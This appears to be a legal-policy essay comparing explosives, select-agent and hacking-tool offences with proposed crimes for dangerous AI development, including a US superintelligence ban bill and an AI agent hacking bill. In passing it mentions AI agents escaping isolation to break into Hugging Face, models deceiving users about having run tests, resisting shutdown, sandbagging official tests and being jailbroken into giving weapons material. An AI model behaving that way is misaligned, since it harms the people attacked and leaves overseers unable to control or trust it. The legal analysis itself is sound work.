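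A large AI company could make little use of the argument about local crimes, since its business crosses state and national borders. The majority's discomfort with an "improbably broad" definition may matter more. If Congress defined a dangerous AI system as any model that could help someone cause serious harm, the definition would cover most chatbots. A court might well refuse to apply it to a student who had modified an old model at home, and other developers would then have to guess where the court would draw the line.

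### Type and quantity in AI

An AI offense based on purpose would have much the same limit as the law of attempt. It would cover the man who retrained a biology model for a subway attack, but not the person who wrote the one-in-twenty memo, because that person's purpose is peaceful. Most frontier developers also have peaceful purposes.

An offense modeled on section 175(b) would have the jury examine the AI model as well as the developer's aims, but a model is weaker evidence of those aims than a germ is. The type and quantity of a germ are good evidence of what someone wants it for. A vaccine laboratory needs modest amounts of particular strains, so its managers would have to explain a large tank of something else. A general-purpose AI model can help one person with chemistry homework and another with a chemical weapon, and the number of copies is poor evidence of purpose because a company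 with one copy can quickly make a thousand. Size is not much evidence of purpose either, since a bigger model may be better at both medical research and hacking.

A model looks more suspicious if its developer has deliberately removed its refusals to help with weapons, but the developer may have a good reason, such as OpenAI's wish to measure its models' hacking abilities. A jury would have to consider the circumstances, as section 175(b) allows. A company could probably justify running such a model for a week on isolated machines, but it would have more trouble justifying a public release, though publishing information about weapons also raises free speech questions.

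AI developers may also possess a dangerous model without knowing it. A microbiologist usually knows which organism is in the flask before growing more of it, but an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training, or months later when somebody finds a better way to use the model.

### Capability lists and tested thresholds

A regulator could address several of these difficulties by adapting select-agent law to list abilities instead of germs, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Each ability would have a standard test and a threshold score. A company whose model reached the threshold would have to register the model, secure it, and refuse to transfer it to anyone unregistered. To convict a company that had not registered its model, prosecutors would have to prove the model's score and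 that the company knew it, but they would not have to prove a bad motive or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The select agent regulations also cover unexpected discoveries. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample must secure and report it, and generally has seven days after identifying it to destroy it or transfer it to a registered facility. An AI developer could similarly have a short period after a bad test result to register the model or delete it. Keeping an unregistered model after that period would be the crime, so nobody would be guilty merely because training had an unexpected result.

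But that rule would reward developers who avoided testing. The doctrine of willful blindness would help prosecutors only if a developer strongly suspected what a test would show, so a legislature would need to require tests for every model above a certain training size and make skipping them an offense.

Testing for an ability is also harder than testing for a germ. Two competent laboratories will normally agree on whether a vial contains plague bacteria, but they could honestly reach different results on an AI model, because its score depends on how they prompt it, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological and other weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but a prosecutor could not win a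 conviction by showing only that a model might have crossed a threshold.

Legislators could reduce this problem by defining the offense by a model's score on an official test, run by a fixed procedure, so that jurors have something definite to decide. As with other abstract-danger offenses, some harmless conduct would be criminal, and a dishonest company might train its model to do badly on the test. Given that uncertainty, a maximum sentence of five years, as for unregistered select agents, would be easier to defend than a minimum of 25 years.

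Like the old cyanide threshold for hazardous waste, the list could become obsolete. Regulators can revise it, as they did in 2012 when they shortened the select-agent list and set stricter security rules for the most dangerous agents on it, but they cannot list a danger that nobody has thought of. Congress kept the purpose offenses when it added the list, and a legislature regulating AI would have good reason to do the same.

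### Smallpox, bombs and superintelligence

Smallpox is a better precedent than nuclear weapons for a ban on superintelligent AI. People who want a ban often make the nuclear comparison, but AI companies can reply that they are building something more like a reactor, which has a peaceful purpose and which Congress allows under license. Private possession of the smallpox virus is a serious crime even for someone trying to save lives. If a superintelligent system would probably escape no matter who built it, its builder's good intentions would matter just as little.

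But society gives up very little under the smallpox ban, because the disease is gone and the government can still authorize research. AI developers promise far larger benefits, and no laboratory test could identify a superintelligence as reliably as existing tests identify a virus.

A near-absolute ban would be easier to justify for the self-copying model that the third developer set out to train. Few customers need such a model, and a government agency could authorize safety researchers to study one in isolation. If the legislature also copied the words "participate in the development of" and the nuclear penalties, a junior engineer could face at least 25 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer knew what the project was meant to produce, which might be difficult if the company had divided the work among several teams.

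## Explosives, dual-use tools and the lawful-purpose defense

Legislators could ban smallpox almost completely because hardly anyone needs it. They can't ban explosives, which quarries use every day, or hacking software, which security firms use to test their clients' networks. In the United States, people who handle explosives mostly need official permission. Britain also requires licenses, but it has a much more serious offense for people who have explosives in suspicious circumstances and cannot prove a lawful reason.

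### Acting without permission

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 842) makes it a crime to run a business importing, making or dealing in explosives without a federal license. Most other people need a permit to receive or transport them. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) checks applicants' backgrounds and the places where they plan to keep explosives. Its storage rules set standards for locks and construction, and require larger amounts to be kept farther from homes and roads. Anyone storing explosives must inspect the storage place at least every seven days and report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it.

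Under the US Code, running an explosives business without a license carries up to ten years in prison, and breaking the storage rules carries up to one. The prosecution does not have to prove for either offense that anyone was in danger. An expert who had worked safely for years without a license would still be guilty, because Congress has decided that unlicensed explosives businesses are too risky and the jury only has to decide whether the defendant ran one.

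But the license requirement covers only businesses. ATF does not require a license from someone who mixes explosives for personal use, such as target practice, although that person would need a permit to transport them.

### What the owner must know

The National Firearms Act requires registration of machine guns and of "destructive devices", such as bombs and grenades. Possessing an unregistered one carries up to ten years in prison. The Act also covers a set of parts designed or intended for making a destructive device, if someone could readily assemble one from them.

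In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a trial judge had dismissed charges of possessing unregistered hand grenades because the law did not require proof that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. The US Supreme Court reinstated the charges, reasoning that nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not an innocent act. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the prosecution still had to prove that the defendants knew they had grenades.

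Harold Staples owned a rifle that contained some machine gun parts. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun because the prosecution should have had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically. Millions of Americans lawfully own rifles, so owning one does not warn a person of possible trouble the way owning a grenade does. The Court also thought up to ten years in prison was a harsh penalty for what might have been an innocent mistake.

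### A permit for large training runs

An AI law on this model would make it a crime to start a training run above a certain size without a permit. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run could hardly be surprised to learn that the government regulates it. Following *Freed* and *Staples*, prosecutors would have to prove that its managers knew roughly how large the run was, but not that they knew the permit was missing. A student who downloads a small model is more like the defendant in *Staples*. If the law required people to register models that can break into well-defended networks, she should be guilty only if she knew her model could do this.

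A regulator, not a jury, would have to judge the danger, and it could refuse a permit without proving anything beyond a reasonable doubt.

The developer who wrote the one-in-twenty memo would be guilty of this offense if she had no permit and innocent of it if she had one, however worried she was. But section 842 also prohibits withholding information or making false statements to get an explosives license. If an AI law did the same, and she had told the regulator that the risk was negligible, her memo would be strong evidence against her.

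Developers might try to stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. Legislators could adapt the National Firearms Act's rule on parts and count the runs together if the developer intended to combine the results. They would also need to avoid the words "engage in the business", which could exempt a wealthy amateur and would lead to disputes over models that a company never meant to sell, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

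The AI equivalent of rules for storing explosives would be rules for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Securing weights poorly or failing to report their theft promptly could be a lesser offense, as it is with explosives.

### Possession in suspicious circumstances

Parliament rushed through the Explosive Substances Act 1883 because it feared Irish nationalist bombings. Under section 4(1), the prosecution must prove that the defendant made an explosive substance, or knowingly had one, in circumstances that create a reasonable suspicion that it was not for a "lawful object", meaning a lawful purpose. The defendant is then guilty unless they prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the purpose was lawful. An "explosive substance" includes ingredients and parts of devices. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

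In *R v Fegan* (1971), Northern Ireland's chief justice, Lord MacDermott, called this a compromise. Parliament had not wanted to ban all possession, but a bomber's intent can be very hard to prove. Fegan, a Catholic living in a Protestant district, had been getting violent threats and had acquired a pistol and ammunition, which counted as explosive substances. He had no firearm certificate. The court quashed his section 4 conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained the defense to the jury. It held that a person can have a lawful purpose for something he has no right to possess. In 1983, English judges similarly accepted self-defense as a possible lawful purpose for a man who had made petrol bombs to protect his property from rioters.

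### *Riding* and *Copeland*

Riding built a pipe bomb from instructions on the internet and kept it at home. He said he was only curious whether he could do it, and his lawyers argued that any purpose that is not criminal is lawful. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Riding* (2009), holding that a defendant must show a positive lawful purpose and that "mere curiosity" could not be a lawful purpose for making a lethal pipe bomb. If he had wanted to test his skill, he could have filled the pipe with sand. According to the case summary *Riding, Regina v*, he also argued that he should only have had to produce some evidence of a lawful purpose, leaving the prosecution to disprove it, but his appeal failed.

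Chez Copeland, a young autistic man, lived with his mother in a terraced house in Coventry. He became interested in bomb disposal after watching the film *The Hurt Locker*. In April 2018, police found at most about ten grams of HMTD, a sensitive high explosive, in his bedroom and the garden shed. He had already set off, or tried to set off, other homemade explosives in the garden six or seven times and filmed the results. Dearden's *Experimenting with explosives can be legal, Supreme Court rules* reports that police evacuated the surrounding houses. Prosecutors charged him under the 1883 Act and with possessing information useful to terrorists.

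Copeland argued that he wanted to experiment and educate himself. The trial judge followed *Riding* and ruled that this could not be a lawful purpose, so the jury would not hear the defense. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court reversed the ruling by three votes to two in *R v Copeland* (2020).

Lord Sales, for the majority, started from the principle that everything is permitted in England unless the law expressly forbids it. No law forbids experimentation or self-education as such, and an 1875 statute had specifically allowed people to make small amounts of gunpowder for chemical experiments. He explained *Riding* by its facts, since Riding had never claimed that he wanted to set off his bomb. Copeland did not need a precise plan, just as Fegan did not have to know when he might fire his pistol. Lord Sales also noted that section 4 applies to chemistry teachers and company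 researchers, who might need the same defense. The Attorney General must consent to any prosecution, so a case against a teacher is unlikely, but the teacher would still be relying on the Attorney General's judgment.

Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Hamblen dissented because they thought "experimentation" did not explain what Copeland was going to do with the explosives, or why. They thought a defendant should have to describe the intended use in enough detail to show that it could be lawful. Explosions in a back garden obviously risk injury, damage and nuisance, and Copeland had not explained how he would avoid them. They considered Fegan's case different because the law of self-defense limits when people may use force and how much.

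On the dissenters' approach, the jury would never have heard Copeland's explanation, though they were right that calling something research does not make it safe. Lord Sales preferred to let the jury consider the danger along with the purpose. If a defendant knew that his experiments would hurt other people or damage their property, or was reckless about it, his purpose would not be wholly lawful and the defense would fail.

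### Experiments that endanger other people

Later that year, two more men who experimented with explosives tried to rely on *Copeland*. One of them, Anthony Holmes, had made gunpowder, HMTD and other explosives at home. His trial judge told the jury that he could not have had a lawful purpose because he had no license. In *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this was wrong but upheld his conviction. His explosions had been a public nuisance and had broken two windows and a paving slab at someone else's house.

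The judges added that experiments with explosives cannot qualify for the defense if they create a risk of harm to other people or their property. That is stricter than Lord Sales's test, which requires an obvious risk, or recklessness, to defeat the defense. Taken literally, the stricter rule would leave *Copeland* with little effect, because very few explosions in a residential garden are free of risk.

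Harry Whittaker kept explosives, a crude homemade bomb and 7.5 kilograms of potassium cyanide in a dirty garden shed in Bedfordshire. He had written to family and friends about using chemicals against racial or religious groups, and at trial he dismissed the messages as politically incorrect humor. A jury convicted him of four offenses under section 4. It acquitted him of two others, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man convicted of making explosive and poisonous substances*. In *R v Harry Whittaker sentencing remarks*, the judge, Mayo (2026), could not be sure that Whittaker had a settled intent to use the explosives or chemicals violently, but was sure that he had put other people at risk. The judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

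Whittaker's case is the strongest argument for an offense based on suspicion. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he was planning an attack, and they probably could not have, but few of his neighbors would have wanted the police to wait.

### Suspicious possession of model weights

An AI version of section 4 could make it a crime to possess the weights of a model with certain dangerous abilities, in circumstances suggesting an unlawful purpose. The weights might be stolen, for example, or the police might find a hacking model with its refusals removed next to a list of hospital networks. The defendant would then have to prove a lawful purpose.

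Keeping high explosives in a garden shed is suspicious in itself, but people download model weights for many ordinary reasons, so whether possessing them is suspicious would depend almost entirely on the circumstances. If the offense also covered ingredients, as the 1883 Act does, it might extend to computer chips and training data.

Curiosity could be a defense for an amateur who trained a self-copying model at home, but prosecutors would cite *Riding* and ask why she hadn't used a harmless substitute, as sand would be for explosives. For example, she could have used a harmless program that copies itself between two isolated machines.

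A frontier developer could easily show that it wants to sell a product or do research. A peaceful purpose is usually enough in biological weapons law, but under *Copeland* it is not enough if the defendant was reckless about hurting others. So if a court found the circumstances suspicious, the person who wrote the one-in-twenty memo could lose her defense, because she recorded a serious risk of killing people and went ahead. Under the stricter wording in *Flint*, most frontier developers might lose theirs.

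The jury would then again have to decide how much risk is too much, as in a reckless endangerment trial, but the developer would bear part of the burden of proof. If experts disagreed about the risk, an endangerment charge would probably fail, but a developer who had to prove that her purpose was wholly lawful could be convicted.

### Hacking tools

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, takes a narrower approach. Article 6 requires countries to criminalize making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, but only if the person intends someone to use it for such a crime. It exempts authorized testing and protection of computer systems. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view of the German offense in 2009, holding that being suitable for hacking is not enough for a program to be covered.

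Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, reproduced in *Computer misuse offences*. It applies to any "article", including a program or electronic data, so it would cover model weights. The section criminalizes making, adapting or supplying an article intending it to be used in a computer offense, or obtaining one for that purpose. It also criminalizes supplying an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in such an offense, even if the supplier does not want to help. The maximum sentence is two years.

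The Act does not define "likely". In its guidance, the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending it to a vetted list of security professionals looks better than posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether:

- the supplier developed it solely to commit computer offenses
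- legitimate sellers offer it widely
- many people have installed it and use it lawfully.

They must prove that the supplier believed criminal use was likely, since suspicion is not enough, and possession alone is not a crime.

Security researchers worried about the offense from the start because, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) noted, many of their own tools are also useful to criminals. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found the guidance generally acceptable but objected that whether a program is on sale proves little, since much software is free. Computer Weekly reports that in a 2020 survey by CyberUp, 80% of security professionals were concerned that they might be prosecuted just for doing their jobs. CyberUp campaigns to change the Act, and its figure measures fear of the whole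 Act, not prosecutions under section 3A. But researchers who fear prosecution may avoid useful work even if no prosecutor would charge them.

The word "likely" would be hard to apply to publishing an AI model's weights. Suppose 100,000 people download a model that is good at hacking, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of using it to commit a crime. Any particular copy is very unlikely to be misused, but about ten crimes will probably follow, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The developer would be innocent if the "article" is each downloaded copy. If it is the model as a whole, any developer who understands these odds would be guilty, as would almost anyone who publishes a popular security tool.

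A legislature could avoid this result by copying Article 6 and covering only models that their developers designed primarily for crime. The UK offense on AI image generators is similarly limited to tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a limit would exempt nearly all general-purpose models, including very dangerous ones.

### A defense for research and testing

American explosives law has a research defense that legislators could adapt for AI. Plastic explosives must normally contain a chemical that helps detectors find them. Under the US Code, a person accused of breaking this rule has a defense if the amount was small and the explosive was intended for and used solely in lawful research, detection training or forensic science. The defendant must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true.

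Limiting researchers to "a small amount" would do little for AI, because models are easy to copy. A legislature could instead limit where the model runs, how long researchers keep it and who has access. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing its agents for research, so a defense based only on purpose would probably have protected it. If the defense had also required effective isolation, OpenAI could not have used it, because the agents reached the internet.

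Conditions can also be so strict that the defense is almost useless. In May 2026, the British government was planning a defense for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. According to sources briefed on the plan and cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people held. These researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. The government was reportedly worried that a broader defense would help criminals. But a similar rule for AI would exclude most independent safety researchers, and anyone who uses AI agents to test other agents.

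### Who bears the cost of proving innocence

| Offense | What the prosecution must prove | What the defendant may prove to avoid conviction |
|---|---|---|
| US explosives business without a license | The defendant ran the business and had no license | No special defense |
| US possession of an unregistered grenade | The defendant knew it was a grenade, and it was unregistered | No special defense |
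| US plastic explosive without the detection chemical | The defendant made or had it | A small amount, solely for lawful research, training or forensics |
| UK explosives in suspicious circumstances | Knowing possession, or making, and reasonable suspicion | A lawful purpose |
| UK supply of a hacking tool | The defendant believed criminal use was likely | No special defense |

A permit system requires a company to pay application fees, undergo inspections and wait for approval before it starts. A frontier developer can manage these requirements, and if the threshold for needing a permit is high enough, smaller developers never have to apply.

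The burden of a law like the 1883 Act falls on whoever happens to look suspicious. Copeland was held in high-security prisons from May 2018 until March 2020, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Autistic man from Coventry cleared of terrorist charges* (2020), an account by his lawyers. After the Supreme Court's decision, prosecutors offered no evidence on the explosives and terrorism charges. He pleaded guilty to possessing explosives without a certificate and to possessing a disguised stun gun, and was sentenced to 22 months, which he had already served. People given such a sentence normally spend only half of it in prison.

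A large AI company accused under such a law would have lawyers, research plans and years of records to prove what it was doing. A student with a modified model and some tasteless messages might have only her own word. If the jury thought her explanation and the prosecution's equally likely, she would be convicted, because she would not have proved hers on the balance of probabilities.

A legislature could reduce this unfairness by adopting the rule Riding wanted, under which a defendant would only have to produce some evidence of a lawful purpose and the prosecution would then have to disprove it. It could also reserve the full reverse burden for companies that train very large models, because they know far more about their own projects than any prosecutor and can be required to keep records.

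## AI development offenses enacted and proposed

Lawmakers have begun to write crimes of this kind for AI, borrowing from several of the older offenses. The most far-reaching measure is a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Narrower measures in the United States, Italy and Britain deal with hacking by AI agents, failure to take safety precautions, and tools or chatbots built for particular harmful uses.

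### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced the bill on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on September 23. The Senate version is S. 5493.

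The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. In a statement released by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The sponsors' September 3 summary gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that met either one would be illegal. The first covers systems that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in many fields or kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

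The finished bill may be narrower. Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create* (2026), is based on an advance copy and describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, with no mention of one that merely matches it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could argue that a product already on sale was an illegal superintelligence if the bill covers systems that match people. Under the narrower wording, the prosecutor would need more evidence and would still have to persuade a jury that the system exceeded people across enough kinds of work.

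The wording on easy modification resembles the firearms rule on sets of parts that can be readily assembled into a bomb. Under it, a developer could not escape the ban by training a powerful model to refuse difficult tasks if a user could remove the refusals with a little more training. But modifications become easier as tools improve, so a model that was legal at release might become illegal without anyone changing it.

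### The precursor traits

Most prosecutions under the bill would probably concern the precursor traits, because a developer would have to build a system with one of them before reaching superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine whose article on the bill is critical, the text defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes some of the others. Between them, they identify these five:

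- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be resistance to shutdown. The sponsors' summary lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities that the new department would have to ensure are removed.

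This is an abstract-danger offense. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a model had put anyone at risk or was likely to become superintelligent, because Congress would already have decided that its abilities were too dangerous. In that respect the list of abilities works like the list of select agents, but registering a model would not make it legal to possess.

Deception is much harder to define than the presence of plague bacteria. A model deceives humans when it bluffs at poker and when it falsely tells a user that it has run a test. Congress might mean only the second kind of behavior, or only deception that helps a model escape control. Unless the text or the department's rules set a threshold, each jury would have to choose one, and critics object that this makes the crime too vague.

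The sponsors have made it hard to argue that the list applies only to future systems. In their September press release, they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, on this description, the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers are building now. That seems right, at least for the most capable models. Some supporters may welcome that result because they want development to slow down. Casar, however, said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But a frontier model that a hospital uses to search for new drugs might also be able to automate AI research.

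### Develop, possess, fund and deploy

The ban on systems with precursor traits applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys one. Deploying includes using the system inside a company as well as releasing it.

Including internal use is important because a law limited to public products would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The ban on development would apply even earlier, during training.

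Possession is the broadest of the four, because people can download the weights of some powerful models and run them on their own hardware. In one test, the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous material about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. If that material would help someone design a weapon, anyone with a copy of the model might possess a banned system, even if they never made it do anything harmful. Smallpox law is just as strict, but people have no everyday reason to keep smallpox, whereas someone might keep a model because it is the cheapest way to summarize documents.

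The word "fund" could cover investors and perhaps large customers who pay for a model in advance. It clearly covers an investor who finances a single training run, but less clearly someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund. A court would probably look for a closer connection between the shareholder's money and the banned system.

In their summary, the sponsors also propose punishing attempts, which could produce the stacked offenses that worried the Law Commission's respondents. For example, a person might be guilty of attempting to fund a model with a trait that could lead to a superintelligence that could harm people, even though others would have to do a great deal more before anyone was hurt.

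### Recklessness about a model's abilities

Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The laws the bill most resembles, the bans on smallpox virus and private nuclear weapons, cover only knowing violations, so it is harsher in this respect.

The difference is justified because AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, a company could train a system it thought would probably have a banned trait and say afterward that it had not been sure. Under a recklessness standard, the company could be guilty because its managers knew the trait was likely and went ahead.

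The bill's offense would also be easier to prove than reckless endangerment. To convict the woman who wrote the one-in-twenty memo of endangerment, prosecutors would have to prove a substantial risk of death, which experts dispute. Under the bill, they might need to prove only a substantial risk that her model would speed up AI research or be able to hack. Most experts could agree on that risk, and her company's own forecasts for the model might be enough to prove it.

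But the offense would not distinguish her from a more careful competitor. A company that trained the same model on isolated machines, tested it for a year and never released it would still have developed and possessed a banned system. Its lawyers would say that these precautions, or the project's benefits, justified the risk. The prosecutor would reply that Congress had already weighed the benefits when it banned the system. I think most judges would side with the prosecutor, because otherwise each developer could ask a jury to reconsider the ban.

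### Penalties and exemptions

The bill's summary lists a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and describes this as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the nuclear weapons ban is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry lighter penalties.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company. That would be a much more serious threat to a frontier developer than the $1 million maximum fine for endangering people with hazardous waste. But prosecutors might hesitate to seek it if it would also put thousands of uninvolved employees out of work.

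The summary does not mention an exemption for safety research. The smallpox and nuclear weapons bans both exempt work that the government runs or authorizes. A researcher studying how to stop models from deceiving people would need a model that does. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems, so the law would have to let someone keep a banned system for a while. A sensible version of the bill would specify who may keep such a system and for how long, as the select-agent rules do for hospital laboratories.

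### The pause and the approval system

The pause on advanced AI differs from the permanent bans. Once the department's rules were in place, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Developing one without following these steps would be an offense similar to operating a nuclear facility without a license, and prosecutors would not have to show what the model could do.

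The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could create a department, hire experts and write the rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and one who liked AI could end it quickly by issuing weak rules. A statute could limit this discretion by setting a deadline and minimum standards.

According to Casar, some people in the technology industry have objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement because they worry that foreign developers would continue. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department toward agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would not depend on those agreements. Sanders replied more generally that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. That is a strong reason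 to restrict the companies, but it does not settle whether violating the restriction should be a crime.

### Prospects and a narrower bill

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had not become law by December 5, 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

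In a podcast interview released on November 11, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. He thought it should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

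When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. But the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill and is not defined. The closest precursor trait concerns what a model can do, and a model that can write software for a hospital's records may also be able to write software for training its successor. If the skinny bill copied this trait, it would ban many of the same models as the existing bill.

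A better approach would be to ban the activity. Congress could, for example, make it a crime to let AI agents design and train a more capable model unless a person reviews and approves each major step. Possessing a capable model would then be legal, and prosecutors could use the company's logs to show whether anyone reviewed the work. Companies would look for ways around the rule, perhaps by having one employee approve hundreds of steps a day. Still, lawmakers could judge a specific act and a specific danger, as the Law Commission recommended instead of broader offenses.

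### Hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a law aimed at a danger that has already occurred. Hawley promoted it at a hearing on September 30, 2026, putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The two senators had introduced the bill by the next day, Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers* (2026).

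At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, especially for computer crimes that no human intended. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) also warns that current law may have no clear answer.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would fill the gap by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its terms appear in a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which describes separate rules for the people who run agents and the companies that develop them:

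- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

Under the bill, the Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. Murphy said executives might go to jail if their products cause damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's current maximum sentences for a first offense mostly range from one to ten years, but the bill might set its own.

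The report's wording of the rule for operators is odd because an AI agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. The drafters may mean that the operator must know the agent will behave in a way that would be reckless for a person. Either way, a small business that had no idea its bookkeeping agent might attack another company's server would not be guilty.

Developers would have less protection, since "should have known" is a negligence standard. The standard would also exclude few frontier developers, because they test their models' hacking abilities and know that the best ones can hack. The main question at trial would therefore be whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill resembles Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act in that respect, although the British law makes the employer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

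Congress could not apply a new criminal law to the Hugging Face break-in, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If the same thing happened after the bill passed, OpenAI would struggle to defend itself as the developer. It could argue that it had to turn off some safeguards to measure its models' abilities, but that would not explain why it had not monitored the agents. It would have a better defense as an operator, since there is no public evidence that anyone knew the agents would attack another company.

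The bill might also apply when a criminal uses someone else's model. Kurt Gaudette, an executive at the security firm Dragos, told the senators that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network. The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to use login credentials. The attacker was already committing a crime, but the bill would let prosecutors also consider whether the developer should have made the model harder to misuse. Developers who publish their models' weights would be in an especially awkward position, because users can remove the safeguards. A jury might have to decide whether publishing a strong hacking model is a failure to take reasonable precautions.

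The bill is mainly about hacking incidents, so it is less of an inchoate offense than the superintelligence ban. A developer who left out every safeguard might not be guilty if no incident occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill announced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would instead impose civil penalties of up to $20 million a day on companies that fail to meet its requirement to be able to shut their models down.

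### Italy's offense of omitting safety measures

Italy's parliament has approved the outline of an offense that would not require actual harm. Law 132 of 2025, the country's general AI law, took effect on October 10, 2025. Article 24 requires the government to create one or more crimes for intentionally or negligently failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The failure would have to cause a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or state security.

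The Italian offense is similar to the German offense of breaching duties while handling hazardous substances and to the American hazardous waste offense. All three require a missing precaution and proof that somebody was in danger. The Italian offense is stricter about fault than the American one, because a company could be guilty even if it never noticed the danger.

Even so, it might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Failing to monitor the agents could easily count as omitting a safety measure, but the known harm was to data and computer systems, and prosecutors would have had to show a danger to people or to the state. The case would have been much stronger if the agents had reached a hospital's network.

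Article 24 also requires the government to take account of how much control a person actually had over the system. That should help a junior engineer whose managers ignored their warnings. It could also help a company that had lost control of its model, even if the loss was its own fault, so the government would need to specify when it measures control.

The law leaves the penalties and the list of safety measures to a later decree. The government had until October 2026 to issue it, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. Without the decree, no one can be charged with the offense, because Article 24 instructs the government and does not apply directly to developers. Parliament created a different AI crime immediately. Harming someone by sharing deceptive AI-generated images, video or audio of them without their consent is punishable by one to five years in prison.

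### Britain's offense on image generators

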